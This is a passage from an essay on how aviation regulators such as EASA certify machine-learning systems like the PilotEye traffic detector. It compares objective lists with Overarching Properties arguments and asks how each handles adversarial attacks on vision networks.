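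That guidance addresses robustness by defining learning assurance as work that provides, among other things, "sufficient generalisation and robustness guarantees", but it doesn't specify how much robustness is sufficient. It also includes objective IS-01 on security risks, so an applicant under the special condition has to consider attacks, but still has to agree with EASA on what counts as enough evidence.

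In its 2023 roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. One early application was for PilotEye, which uses cameras and neural networks to spot drones, gliders and other aircraft that may not transmit their position. According to *Behind the Scenes*, an article by the developers in Future Transport News, the avionics manufacturer Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, with EASA validating in parallel. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected that EASA might first approve runway-overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection. In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft still carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

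These are sensible first products for security because they advise a pilot instead of steering. If an attacker hides a glider from PilotEye, the pilot can still look out of the window, though a pilot who trusts the system may look less often. An applicant can rely on the pilot's lookout to limit the severity of an attack. This argument would not work for the runway camera, which steers through the autopilot.

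### What a certifier can reject

A list of objectives gives a certifier clear grounds to reject an application that leaves out something on the list. If an applicant under EASA's guidance submitted no adversarial test cases, the certifier could cite LM-13. A list is much less useful against a danger it omits. The level D sign reader met its robustness objective with tests in bad light, and DO-178C had no objective that a certifier could have cited to require an attack test.

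Lists of objectives also leave more to judgement than they seem to. Dmitriev and colleagues could not meet some level C objectives and justified the gaps by citing their two-network architecture. That justification mainly assumes that the networks fail independently. Had they written this assumption down, a certifier would have had a specific claim to test.

Overarching Properties allow a certifier to challenge any premise. In the runway alignment example, the certifier could ask why the word "non-adversarial" is in the requirement and refuse to accept innocuity until the applicant answers, but only if the certifier notices the word. Two certifiers could reach different decisions on the same product, which is less likely when both work from the same list.

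The more serious worry is that an applicant can shape an argument to fit its product. Paul and colleagues deliberately keep their premises general and do not prescribe how to support them. In the level A example, they changed the innocuity argument to let other equipment provide the mitigation, because the network and its filter could not solve a problem alone. The change makes engineering sense, since comparing cameras can catch a wrong reading, but an applicant could make similar changes until other parts of the aircraft had to handle every difficulty.

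One safeguard is that all three properties must use the same context, so an applicant cannot describe the operating conditions broadly for intent and narrowly for innocuity. Another is that once somebody publishes a working painted panel, it becomes a known abnormal condition that the argument for correctness must address. Luettig and colleagues add that the authority must first approve the proposed means of compliance. They consider this extra work worthwhile for machine learning, where no established standard exists.

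A certifier could also test an argument by applying it to a product that ought to fail. If the simplified weighted-sum network were accurate on ordinary pictures, it would pass tests with random noise and meet the level D objectives, and neither of the network failures in GE's hazard table would exclude it. Yet deliberately chosen changes to the pictures easily fool it. To cover such changes in DO-178C, a committee would have to agree on a new objective. In an Overarching Properties argument, the certifier could add a single defeater, "an attacker may choose the change", and require every later applicant to answer it.
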